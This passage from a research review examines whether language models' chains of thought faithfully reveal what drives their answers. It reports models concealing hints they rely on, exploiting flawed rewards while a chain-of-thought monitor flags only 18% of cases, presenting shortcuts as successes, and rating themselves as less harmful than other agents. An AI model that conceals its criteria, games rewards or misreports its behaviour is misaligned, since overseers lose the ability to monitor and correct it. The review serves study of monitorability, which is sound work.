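Acknowledgement rates also depend heavily on the hint. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model may need to discuss a harmful hint because it conflicts with its own working, but it can leave a helpful one unmentioned. The average rate for a set of hints therefore depends partly on which hints the researchers chose.

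Some newer agents mention their shortcuts more often. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents had exploited a flaw in the task's scoring. In 59.3% of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut in writing or questioned whether the method was valid. But in 42.7% of the runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. The tasks differed from those used in 2025, and the experiment had not trained the agents to take the shortcuts, so these results are not evidence that the 2025 rates have improved.

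*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (November 2026) examined learned shortcuts more directly, by comparing reinforcement learning with an automatic search for a better prompt in settings where the reward had a flaw. When a prompt led a model to exploit the flaw frequently, the prompt often described the strategy in detail. Models that had learned to exploit the flaw through reinforcement learning mentioned the strategy less consistently, and generally only in passing. This is probably because a prompt can work only through its words, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

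A chain of thought can be useful even when it leaves out an influence. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, examines whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and reports experiments suggesting that it might. Whether it does depends on the behaviour. The loan model could follow its rule without any working, so a single response might show no trace of the rule.

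### Looking for the criterion inside the model

If the written reasoning leaves out a criterion, researchers might still find it in the model's internal activity. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, tried this on a small model, Gemma 3 1B. They used GRPO to train it to rely on answer hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning. The model scored 98% with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned a hint. They created this behaviour deliberately, so the result shows that it is possible but not how often it would arise unintentionally.

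They used cross-layer transcoders, which approximate a model's internal computation using simpler components called features. Other researchers had trained the transcoders on the original Gemma model, so Singhal and Kumar reasoned that wherever the approximation failed on the new model, GRPO must have changed the computation. The changes were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features were active on every prompt they tested in the new model, but on none in the original.

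They propose these two features as possible parts of a mechanism for hiding the hint. They also found that the pattern of approximation errors was nearly the same for prompts with correct and incorrect hints (correlation 0.971). They take this as proof that the model conceals hints in the same way regardless of their content.

That conclusion is too strong, because the part of the change specific to hints was only about a tenth of the total change from GRPO, and the transcoders could not separate hint-reading from harmless changes in format. If two kinds of prompt share a new format, that could produce a high correlation even if the model has no mechanism for concealment. The two features might also belong to the new format. The analysis therefore detected that training had changed the model, and roughly where, but did not identify the criterion it had taught.

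*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the tool on a Boolean toy model whose real computation was known. It found that the transcoders could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of single-step ones, which matched the model's behaviour but not how it worked. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), which used internal probes instead, found that the choice of baseline substantially changed what the probes seemed to show about a model after GRPO training.

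### Describing learned behaviour when asked

Models can sometimes describe a tendency they learned from examples that never stated it. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky options, and then asked the models about themselves. The models reported their new tendencies with significant accuracy, although nothing in the conversation hinted at them, according to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025).

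Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with open models. One model learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one, and another learned to write insecure code. Others learned a game in which the player gets someone to say a secret word without saying it first. These are the shares of answers that the researchers classed as showing awareness of the behaviour:

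| Learned behaviour | Example of a question | Fine-tuning across all layers | Fine-tuning a small part of one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% | 85% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% | 66% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | What word do you want the user to say? Define it. | 68% | 56% |

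Adding one fixed vector to the model's activations had nearly the same effect as the smaller kind of fine-tuning. This suggests that the training may have strengthened a general trait, such as a preference for risk, which affected both the model's choices and its descriptions of itself. Similarly, according to one comment on the loan study, a model may already have an internal representation of unsafe code that fine-tuning can switch on, but it is less likely to have one for favouring Canadians.

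Plunkett and colleagues tested preferences too arbitrary for a single trait to explain. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between two apartments that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100, and the decision-maker picked the option o with the higher score:

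$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Here oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, on a common scale. Suppose natural light has a weight of 80 and floor area has a weight of −40, and two apartments are equal on the other three attributes. An apartment with values of 0.9 for light and 0.7 for area scores 72 − 28 = 44. One with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 4 = 36, so Macbeth picks the first.

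The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights the decision-makers gave to each attribute. They then used a new set of the models' choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a similar decision and report how heavily they weighted each attribute.

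The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports barely correlated with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about apartments could not explain the result. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their choices, because no choices appeared in those conversations. Still, a correlation of about 0.5 means the reports accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for decision-makers not included in that training.

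Fine-tuning on choices may have separately trained the models to report matching weights. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models found the weights by introspection.

Models describe their ordinary behaviour much less well. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the predictions with the models' measured behaviour. The correlation was only 0.04 when the models saw a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well (0.28). Models from leading companies in 2026 were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour than smaller ones.

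The models also made themselves look better by predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model that had learned to reject Americans might therefore deny it, even if it could report a harmless preference accurately.

Blandfort and Pawar mostly tested tendencies that the models already had, many of them shared with other models, whereas Plunkett and colleagues had just taught their models random weights. A generic answer can be fairly accurate about existing tendencies but not about random weights, so the results are compatible. Fine-tuning can enable a model to report a specific preference without giving it reliable knowledge of its behaviour in general.

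### Using a criterion and stating it

The main experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect whether a model reports a criterion:

| Learned criterion | Training | What the researchers asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality in loan decisions | Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward | Reasoning, then a recommendation | Never given as a reason |
| Hints to wrong answers | Reinforcement learning that rewarded the wrong answer | Reasoning, then an answer | Mentioned less than 2% of the time in most environments |
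| Risk, insecure code or a secret word | Fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour | A description of the model's own tendency | 56–100% of answers showed awareness |
| Weights for five attributes | Fine-tuning on example choices | A number for each named attribute | Correlation of about 0.5 |

In the first two experiments, the model had to state the criterion unprompted while doing another task. In the other two, the researchers asked directly about the behaviour, and Plunkett and colleagues also listed the attributes. They point out that studies of chains of thought usually test whether a model spontaneously reports what influenced it, while theirs tests whether it can report it. A model might be able to report that nationality decides its recommendations but not mention it unless asked.

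The contrast therefore shows that a criterion's absence from a chain of thought is poor evidence that the model cannot describe it. It does not show that reinforcement learning makes models less able to describe what they learned than fine-tuning does, because the models also differed and a chat model might avoid admitting to some of the criteria.

Researchers could compare the training methods directly by teaching the same loan rule to two copies of one model, one by fine-tuning on example decisions and the other by reinforcement learning. They could check whether each copy cites nationality in its reasoning, then ask it in a new conversation to rate the importance of nationality, income and the other attributes from −100 to 100. If both copies gave nationality a high weight but neither had cited it, then both can report the criterion when asked but leave it out of their reasoning. If only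 the fine-tuned copy gave it a high weight, the training method would be a more likely cause of the other copy's failure to report it. Repeating the test with a less sensitive attribute, such as occupation, would help distinguish a model that cannot report its criterion from one that denies using it.

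## Does the explanation keep up when reasoning goes past the taught rules?

A model's written reasoning can keep up with what it has learned, but not reliably, and few researchers have measured both. The closest evidence comes from chess, where two models reached similar strength but only one still wrote reasoning that matched its moves. Experiments with known rules show that a model can also write a valid step and depend on it without stating the rules that justify it.

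### Two ways of teaching chess

Chess engines play far better than people, so they can grade every move a language model makes. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) used one to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before training, the model gave a legal move in only 8% of positions, which fits the gaps in chess knowledge that Hwang and colleagues found in other language models. Most of its later chess ability must therefore have come from the training.

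The researchers compared several kinds of SFT examples. Two worked best:

- Single-move data shows a board and gives the engine's best move at once, such as f4g2 (the piece on f4 goes to g2).
- Line data shows a board and gives the next four to six moves by both sides under best play, followed by the change in the engine's evaluation.

Neither kind contains reasoning in words, but in the main runs the researchers mixed each with smaller amounts of other material, including chess reasoning written by another language model. Both models were therefore trained on some reasoning in words before reinforcement learning began.

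Reinforcement learning then used four tasks in equal shares:

| Task | How the researchers scored it |
|---|---|
| Play the best move, without a list of legal moves | Whether the move is legal, and its rank among the legal moves, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) |
| Pick the best of five moves | Right or wrong |
| Pick the worst of five moves | Right or wrong |
| List every legal move of one piece | Overlap between the model's list and the true list |

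For the last task, if a piece has five legal moves and the model lists four, three of them correct, the two lists share three out of six distinct moves, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5. The training used about 16,000 problems, with eight attempts at each. It rewarded good answers, but not accurate statements about the board or reasoning that led to the answer.

These are the results before and after reinforcement learning, for models that had each learned from 60 million tokens of SFT data:

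| Measure | Single-move data | Line data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 55% → 98% | 52% → 93% |
| Average rank of the legal moves played | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.75 |
| Best of five moves | 29% → 60% | 28% → 57% |
| Worst of five moves | 33% → 58% | 33% → 62% |
| Moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal | 48% → 83% | 48% → 88% |
| Quality of the reasoning, from 1 to 10 | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

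Both models eventually chose better moves than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, whose legal moves had an average rank of 0.66. The single-move model played somewhat better moves, but its reasoning no longer matched its choices. In one response, it considered moving the king to f2, then discussed making the rooks more active, and then answered b2b3, a move it had not mentioned.

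The quality score is the average of three ratings that gpt-oss-120b gave to each of 400 responses, for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness. Faithfulness here means agreement between the reasoning and the final move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also chart faithfulness separately, and the chart shows the same contrast between the two models. The average alone implies that the single-move model's faithfulness was low after training. Its average was 2.2 and no rating can be below 1, so its faithfulness rating must have been below 5.

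Safe, pointless moves, such as shuffling a rook back and forth, made up 12% of the single-move model's choices, compared with 25% of the line model's. The single-move model's improvement did not come from making such moves or from writing more.

False statements about the board became rarer in both models. By the end, 83% of the moves that the single-move model mentioned were legal, up from 48%. Checking those claims against the board would have made the reasoning seem more trustworthy, even as it became less connected to the move the model chose.

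### How far the chess result can be trusted

The judge's faithfulness ratings agreed only moderately with those of two of the researchers, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.43. The judge's ratings also seem sensitive to how the scoring is done. The 2025 preprint *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains* identified another kind of data that kept reasoning faithful, written explanations of where a proposed move would lead. In an earlier version of the results, the average quality for the model trained on this data rises from 5.3 to 6.1 during reinforcement learning. In the final paper it falls from 4.3 to 2.4, although the model's chess scores are identical. The final paper also no longer includes the claim about this kind of data.

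The contrast between single moves and lines was also much weaker in smaller runs. With 15 million tokens of SFT data and half as much reinforcement learning, the average fell from 4.6 to 2.1 after pure single-move data and from 4.2 to 2.4 after pure line data. Line data alone therefore did not prevent the drop, though its effect may appear only with more training. A large run that used single-move data first and line data afterwards produced the best player and kept its reasoning at 4.8, which shows that strong play and matching reasoning can occur together. All of these runs started from the same base model.

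A low rating is more informative than a high one. If the chosen move never comes up in the reasoning, the reasoning cannot be a full account of the choice. But a model could also get a high rating for reasoning that only justified a move it had already picked. Dionisopoulos and colleagues did not test whether changing the reasoning would change the move, so their result for line data shows that the two agree but not whether the reasoning caused the move.

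### Why lines might help

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that line data gave the model an internal picture of the game, including how each move changes the position and how good the result is, which let it reason towards a move in words. They think single-move data produced skill that the model could not put into words, so it may have decided on a move and then tried to rationalize it.

If that is right, one would expect the line model to understand positions better. Two tests that were not part of reinforcement learning give mixed support:

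| Test | Single-move data | Line data |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the board, such as whether a king is in check | 39.5% → 71.1% | 60.9% → 64.7% |
| Checkmates in unusual positions | 7.0% → 5.3% | 8.3% → 8.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the single-move model answered questions about the board better than the line model did, so its reasoning did not fail for lack of basic knowledge. The line model found more of the unusual checkmates, but the gap is about 19 puzzles out of 600. Neither test measures whether a model knows what the board will look like several moves later, which is the knowledge the explanation relies on most.

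A rival explanation is that each dataset taught the model a different habit. Single-move data trains the model to go straight from a board to a move. The outcome reward could then strengthen that direct route, leaving the written reasoning with no effect on the move. In line data, every move after the first has to follow from earlier moves, so the model practises continuing from its own text. It also gets less practice at answering immediately. A single-move example has about four tokens to learn from and a line has at least four times as many, so the same amount of training text contains far fewer first moves.

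This explanation doesn't require any difference in chess understanding. A line starts with the best move and continues with its consequences. In a less flattering version of the explanation, a model used to writing in this order might choose a move immediately, write it down and then describe what comes next, which would look faithful to a judge.

Researchers could separate the explanations by training a third model on single-move chess data mixed with long sequences from an invented game. This model would practise continuing from its own text without learning more about chess. If its reasoning still matched its moves, habit would be the better explanation. Researchers could also test whether any of these models rely on their reasoning by replacing the move chosen in the reasoning with another sensible move and checking whether the final answer changes to match.

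### Reasoning written in moves

It is hard to say exactly when prose matches a chess move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by leaving out prose. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, written entirely as moves. Before answering a puzzle, a model writes out several ways the game might continue.

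To make examples for SFT, the researchers sampled continuations from one of their pretrained models. They merged those that began with the same moves into a tree of possible games, then wrote out its branches one after another. The model learned to write the branches and then commit to the best one. In these examples the answer is always one of the branches in the reasoning, so the model is directly taught to match its answer to its reasoning. A program can check this match, whereas Dionisopoulos and colleagues had to ask a judge.

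Reinforcement learning used GRPO, with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. Both the answers and the reasoning improved. The models proposed better moves for themselves and predicted better replies by the opponent. They were also more likely to write down the correct move and to choose the best of the candidates they had written. But they mostly learned to consider more alternatives rather than to look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

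Some of the new choices went beyond a simple sharpening of old preferences. Sharpening in its plainest form raises every move's probability to the same power α and rescales:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)^{\alpha}$$

With α = 2, three moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would end up at about 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely move gains probability, but the order never changes. Shen and colleagues found that this formula fitted their models only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also strengthened some wrong moves and lifted some correct ones from below 5% into the model's top three. Sharpening alone can't lift a move into the top three if it started outside them.

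The averages suggest that the written branches often kept up in those cases, since correct moves appeared in the reasoning more often. But they don't show whether a move that rose from almost nothing had first come up in a branch, or whether the model simply came to prefer it. The branches also give no reasons for preferring one line to another, so a reader can see what the model considered but not how it chose.

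Some evidence suggests that the model's choice of move depends on the branches. SFT on answers alone improved pass@1, but for the larger models, adding the reasoning gave a higher pass@16, especially on harder puzzles, presumably because different branches led to different moves. The researchers already sample 128 sets of branches per puzzle to estimate how likely the model is to play each move. Comparing its choices after different sets would measure how much the branches affect them.

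### What a macro step leaves out

In chess, nobody can list the rules behind a good move. In a Boolean circuit the rules are known, so it is possible to say exactly what an explanation omits. Take this circuit:

g₁ = NOT B

g₂ = B XOR g₁

g₃ = A AND g₂

g₄ = C OR g₃

A model that uses one taught rule at a time first works out that g₂ = 1, because exactly one of B and NOT B is 1. It then finds that g₃ = A, because A AND 1 is always A. The answer is C OR A. After reinforcement learning, the model that Abdulsalam and colleagues trained could take a macro step straight to g₃ = A.

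That line is valid, as anyone can confirm by trying the four combinations of values for A and B. But it is an incomplete explanation because it leaves out both facts that make it true. The model may still rely on it. A tester could check by changing the line to g₃ = B and letting the model continue. If the model then answers C OR B, it was working from the line.

A step can be valid and part of how the model reached its answer even if the model leaves out the step's justification. Such a chain of thought would count as faithful in a test that deletes or changes whole lines, because the test can't detect what happens within a line.

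The omission matters because different methods can produce the same line. One model might use the fact that B XOR NOT B is always 1. Another might follow a crude rule, such as keeping whichever part of the expression appears only once. That rule gives the right result for all three shortcuts the trained model used, since each keeps X, which appears once, and drops Y, which appears twice. It would fail on absorption, where X appears twice, and the model never applied absorption.

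Training may well have discouraged such a rule by including circuits on which it fails, so there is no strong reason to think the model used it. But the written step is consistent with the rule. Testing the model on A AND (B XOR B) would separate the two methods, because B XOR B is 0, which makes the whole expression 0, while the rule of thumb would give A.

Abdulsalam and colleagues showed in their audit that the written steps were valid, but did not test whether the model relied on them. The effect of the token limit suggests indirectly that it did. If the model could have worked out the answer without intermediate lines, the limit would hardly have mattered, because it could have written the answer straight away. But it failed on most of the hardest circuits, probably because it needed lines that it had no room to write.

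They compare macro steps to lemmas and standard manoeuvres in mathematics, which also pack several steps into one. A mathematician who uses a lemma can usually point to a proof of it. One could similarly ask the model to expand g₃ = A into single taught steps, and it might well succeed, since it learned those steps in SFT. But the model would be producing this explanation after the fact. The expansion would show that the model can justify the shortcut, even though it might have reached g₃ = A some other way.

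### Does difficulty force a model to use its reasoning?

There is reason to hope that the most important reasoning will stay visible, because a language model can do only so much computation before it has to produce the next token. If a problem takes more successive steps than fit in that computation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The model should therefore depend more on its own text as problems get harder. In Xin's box-swapping task, for example, even capable models did no better than chance on the longer problems when they could not write out the steps.

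*Where does hint following and concealment arise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar pattern in tests of eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, including wrong ones. When a hint was useful only after some calculation, they wrote the calculation out. The post also compares four public versions of the model OLMo-3, from pretraining to RLVR, and argues that the later training stages change how faithful the reasoning is, sometimes for the worse.

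Jia and Mu provide the most extensive evidence that difficulty matters. They put an error into one step and made the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B's results differed between benchmarks, and they varied by a similar amount within one benchmark, MMLU. Its questions all have the same four-option format, yet the share of continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in the global facts category.

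The size of the error made little difference. Adding 1 to a number misled the model about as often as doubling it. In a statistical model of 28,584 continuations, the difficulty of the task accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. (These are shares of what the statistical model could explain, not of all the variation.)

Two other models gave less uniform results:

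| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B: usual accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: followed the error | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B: usual accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B: followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.3% | 12.4% | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 40.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 65.5% | 20.2% | 16.8% |

Llama showed the same pattern as Gemma. It was weaker on every benchmark and also followed errors more often, which suggests that following errors depends on how hard a task is for the particular model. The DeepSeek model rarely followed errors on the first two benchmarks.

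Some of the automatic labels on BIG-Bench Hard were wrong. When two people checked a random sample of the Gemma continuations, they classed 24% of those from BIG-Bench Hard as following the error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the benchmarks stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, but the true differences are probably smaller than those reported.

A less reassuring interpretation is that a model may follow an inserted error because it can't tell that anything is wrong, rather than because it needs its own reasoning to reach the answer. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the errors were mostly false statements, such as a confident claim that a certain option is clearly correct. A model that finds the question hard has little basis for rejecting such a claim. This objection applies less to the arithmetic problems, where a changed number can carry through the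 calculation. Llama followed those errors about 78% of the time, even more often than Gemma.

Jia and Mu say that their test measures how far the text constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation. They are pessimistic about monitoring. On easy tasks, the answer doesn't depend on the chain of thought, so reading the chain reveals little. On hard tasks, mistakes in the chain carry through to the answer before anyone can step in. This second concern seems too pessimistic when a reader checks the reasoning before acting on the answer, because mistakes that are visible and affect the answer are the ones worth finding.

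Reinforcement learning complicates the hopeful argument, because it changes how much a model can do at once. Suppose a problem takes n applications of taught rules, and the model can combine up to m of them in one written step. It then needs at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{m} \right\rceil$$

lines, where the brackets mean rounding up. A problem that takes eight rules needs eight lines when m = 1, four when m = 2 and two when m = 4. At m = 8 the only line left is the answer. The model has become better at the problem, and the necessity that kept its reasoning on the page has gone. Only a longer problem would bring it back.

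Harder problems can also make a model's reasoning less informative to a reader. Xiong and colleagues found that models disclose hints in their reasoning less often on harder test problems, some of which may be too hard for the model to solve however much it writes.

Together with Jia and Mu's results, this suggests that reasoning is most informative on problems in between, which the model can solve only by writing out the steps. One could check this by sorting problems by a model's success rate with and without a chain of thought, then measuring how often it follows errors and how often it discloses hints on the same problems.

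Reinforcement learning also tends to add most on problems at the edge of a model's ability. New reasoning may therefore be easiest to follow soon after the model acquires it, and harder as the model compresses it into routine. The experiments with macro steps fit the second part of this prediction, since the model moved from single rules to combined ones during training, but nobody measured how much it relied on its reasoning along the way. Recording both the number of rules the model skips and its causal importance of reasoning (CIR) at regular intervals during training would show whether the two change together.

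### Proofs that a program has checked

Proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. Many of the AI proofs of 2026 passed such a check, so readers can accept those theorems without trusting the model or its explanation of its reasoning.

Like the audit of the Boolean circuits, the check tests validity. A proof can pass without showing why the result holds. For example, Lean can prove in one line that A AND (B XOR NOT B) equals A by trying all four combinations of values, without stating that B XOR NOT B is always 1. Other machine-checked proofs do explain why their results hold.

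The proof also doesn't record how the model found it. The finished file could be the same whether the model worked forwards from the assumptions, worked backwards from the goal, adapted a proof it had seen in pretraining, or tried thousands of variations until one passed. The preceding chain of thought might contain errors that the final proof avoids, or describe a different approach.

The checker also doesn't test whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Someone still has to judge that, as experts did for the program specifications in *AUXSPEC*.

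These gaps matter to someone who wants to predict what the model will do on the next problem, particularly on a task such as judging a loan application, where no program can check the answer. They may not matter to a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true.

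## Can faithfulness itself be rewarded?

Researchers can reward faithfulness only indirectly, through something a program can measure, such as how much the answer changes when the chain of thought is cut short. Several such rewards have made models depend more on their reasoning or disclose more of what influenced them, usually with no loss of accuracy in the studies that measured it. Other attempts failed or backfired because a model could earn the reward without becoming more faithful.

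### Rewarding reliance and clarity

Yu and colleagues added their own two measures to the outcome reward. In one set of runs, each attempt earned

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

and in another, α × SR took the place of the CIR term. CIR measures how much the answer depends on the chain, and SR whether a second model can recover the answer from the chain alone. To save computing time, the researchers cut each chain at intervals of a tenth of its length instead of after every token. Setting α or β to 1 worked best.

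The extra term gives GRPO a training signal even after the model has mastered a task. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are correct, but three have a CIR of 0.05 and one has a CIR of 0.45. With the outcome reward alone, every advantage is zero. With β = 1, the attempt whose answer depended more on its reasoning gets an advantage of +1.73, and the others get −0.58.

Both measures rose, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Training on one measure generally improved the other too, which is reassuring because a model would have to game them in different ways. It could raise CIR by relying on a code that no reader understands, and SR by writing clear steps that it doesn't use to reach its answer.

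The gains also held under the stricter version of SR, so the models had not simply learned to copy the question into their chains. The chains contained more of the intermediate steps each task required. But the extra rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks the starting model almost never solved, because these rewards carry no information about how to solve a task.

These checks would not catch one way of gaming CIR. CIR averages over cuts along the whole chain, so a model could raise it by writing filler first and doing the real reasoning at the end.

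### Why a similar reward failed

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, rewarded reliance in a different kind of task. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation, reasoned about it, and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice about 13% of the time. The reward was

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\text{dep})$$

where dep is 1 if the full reasoning led to a different decision from reasoning cut off partway, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision therefore earned 1.3 or 1, and a wrong one earned nothing.

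The reliance reward made no clear difference. On macro-F1, a score that gives speaking and silence equal weight, the model scored 0.536 before training and 0.520 after training on accuracy alone. Training with two versions of the reliance reward gave 0.549 and 0.500, differences within the variation between training runs.

A control experiment suggests that the bonus went wrong by rewarding the model for depending on the presence of a reasoning section, whatever the section contained. Cutting the original model's reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. With its reasoning mode switched off, this model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and disrupting the reasoning pushed it back towards speaking. Since nearly all the changes were from silence to speech, the bonus must also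 have gone mainly to correct decisions to stay silent.

The gap between the two rates, 12.6 percentage points, is a better measure of reliance on content, because it shows how much keeping half of the real reasoning helps to preserve the decision. Mendi and Bent repeated each kind of training three times and measured this gap:

| Reward | Gap in each of three runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|
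| Accuracy only | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Accuracy and reliance | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

No run exceeded the original model's 12.6. Someone who compared only one run of each kind could have concluded that the reliance reward helped a great deal or that it did harm.

GRPO also got little training signal, because in about 15 of every 16 groups all the attempts earned the same reward. The bonus applied only to correct decisions, so it could not help when every attempt made the same wrong one. More varied sampling cut the share of groups with identical rewards to about 3 in 16, but performance levelled off at about the same point.

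CIR also relies on cutting the chain, so it could have the same flaw, but this is less likely to explain Yu and colleagues' results on the puzzles. On many of those tasks, cutting the chain hardly changed the answer before they added the new reward, so disruption alone had little effect. SR, which involves no cutting, also rose when they rewarded CIR.

### Rewarding a model for naming what influenced it

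A model can depend on its reasoning and still leave out what shaped it, as the loan model did with nationality. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded disclosure instead. They inserted a word or phrase into a question, checked whether the model's decision changed, and then asked the model to explain its decision on the altered question. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the decision or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

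In one illustration, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on insertions that were either neutral words or opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Half of the insertions changed the model's decision, so a model could not score well by always or never mentioning the insertion.

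The models first learned through SFT to say yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from between −0.01 and 0.11 to between 0.54 and 0.66. If a model says yes half the time, a correlation of 0.66 means that it is right in about 83% of cases. But when these models explained their decisions, they still failed to name the influences they had learned to detect, and often wrote that the word had not affected them.

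After reinforcement learning, the models tended to mention the insertions that influenced them. The correlation between influence and mention reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen on neutral words, and 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen on opinions. The paper reports the same two opinion scores for SFT, so one pair may be a copying error. The skill carried over to other datasets but only weakly to the other kind of insertion. After training on neutral words, Llama reached 0.18 on opinions, while Qwen showed no transfer. Training on opinions did not transfer to neutral words.

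This does not show that reinforcement learning teaches disclosure better than SFT. The SFT models were trained to answer yes or no, while the reinforcement learning models were trained to write explanations. A fairer comparison would use SFT models trained on explanations that name the right influences.

Cheah and colleagues did not measure the effect on task accuracy. They also labeled insertions as influential or not by testing each model before training. If training then changed the model's decisions to match those labels, the score could rise without the explanations improving. Explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, which reduces the risk of a false mention but gives the reader less information.

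The method would face two problems with a rule like the one about nationality. Someone would have to think of varying nationality. The loan model also never gave nationality as a reason, so GRPO would have no honest explanation to reinforce. A few worked examples might solve the second problem, as they did for useful written steps in Yu and colleagues' puzzles.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

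Jia and colleagues describe counterfactual simulation training (Hase and Potts, 2026) as rewarding chains of thought that help a second model, the simulator, predict what the first model would do if the question were different. The method does not require the first model to name any particular factor.

Of the methods here, this one comes closest to rewarding a good explanation of a macro step. If a model jumps from A OR (B XOR B) to A, the result alone helps a simulator little with the next circuit, so adding that anything XOR itself is 0 should raise the reward. CIR and SR don't specifically reward that sentence, since without it the model can still rely on the result and a capable reader can still recover the answer.

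As with any test of this kind, a false explanation can still earn the reward if the changed questions are badly chosen.

### Teaching models to admit to exploiting a reward

Some methods aim to make models admit when they are exploiting a flaw in their reward. According to Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) rewrote chains of thought to disclose the influence of cues in the prompt, then fine-tuned the model on them before reinforcement learning began. Such training requires developers to know in advance what the model might exploit.

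Yan and Hewitt tried to remove that requirement. They trained three models on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
- The model had to compare two responses that people had rated equally, but the reward favoured the one written by Google's Gemini over the one written by Anthropic's Claude.
- The model had to write a correct program, but the reward went to programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

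After ordinary reinforcement learning, the models exploited the flaw in 87% of their responses on average, and a monitor reading their chains of thought flagged only 18% of those cases. In the first task, the models mostly used their chains of thought to plan how to stay within the length limit, then wrote answers up to three times the limit. In some of the programming runs, the chains of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

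As a remedy, the researchers first asked another language model to describe what the reward favours, based on a selection of scored responses. From eight descriptions, they kept the one that most improved an untrained model's score when added to the prompt. They then restarted training with this description in the prompt for half of the attempts. When updating the model, they removed the description from the prompt, so the model learned to write the rewarded attempts, including their reasoning, without it. At test time, the models got ordinary prompts.

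The monitor now flagged 85% of the exploiting responses. The goal was explicit in the chains, for example "We need to produce buggy solution". The models still exploited the flaw in 79% of their responses, so the behaviour had become more open but not much less common.

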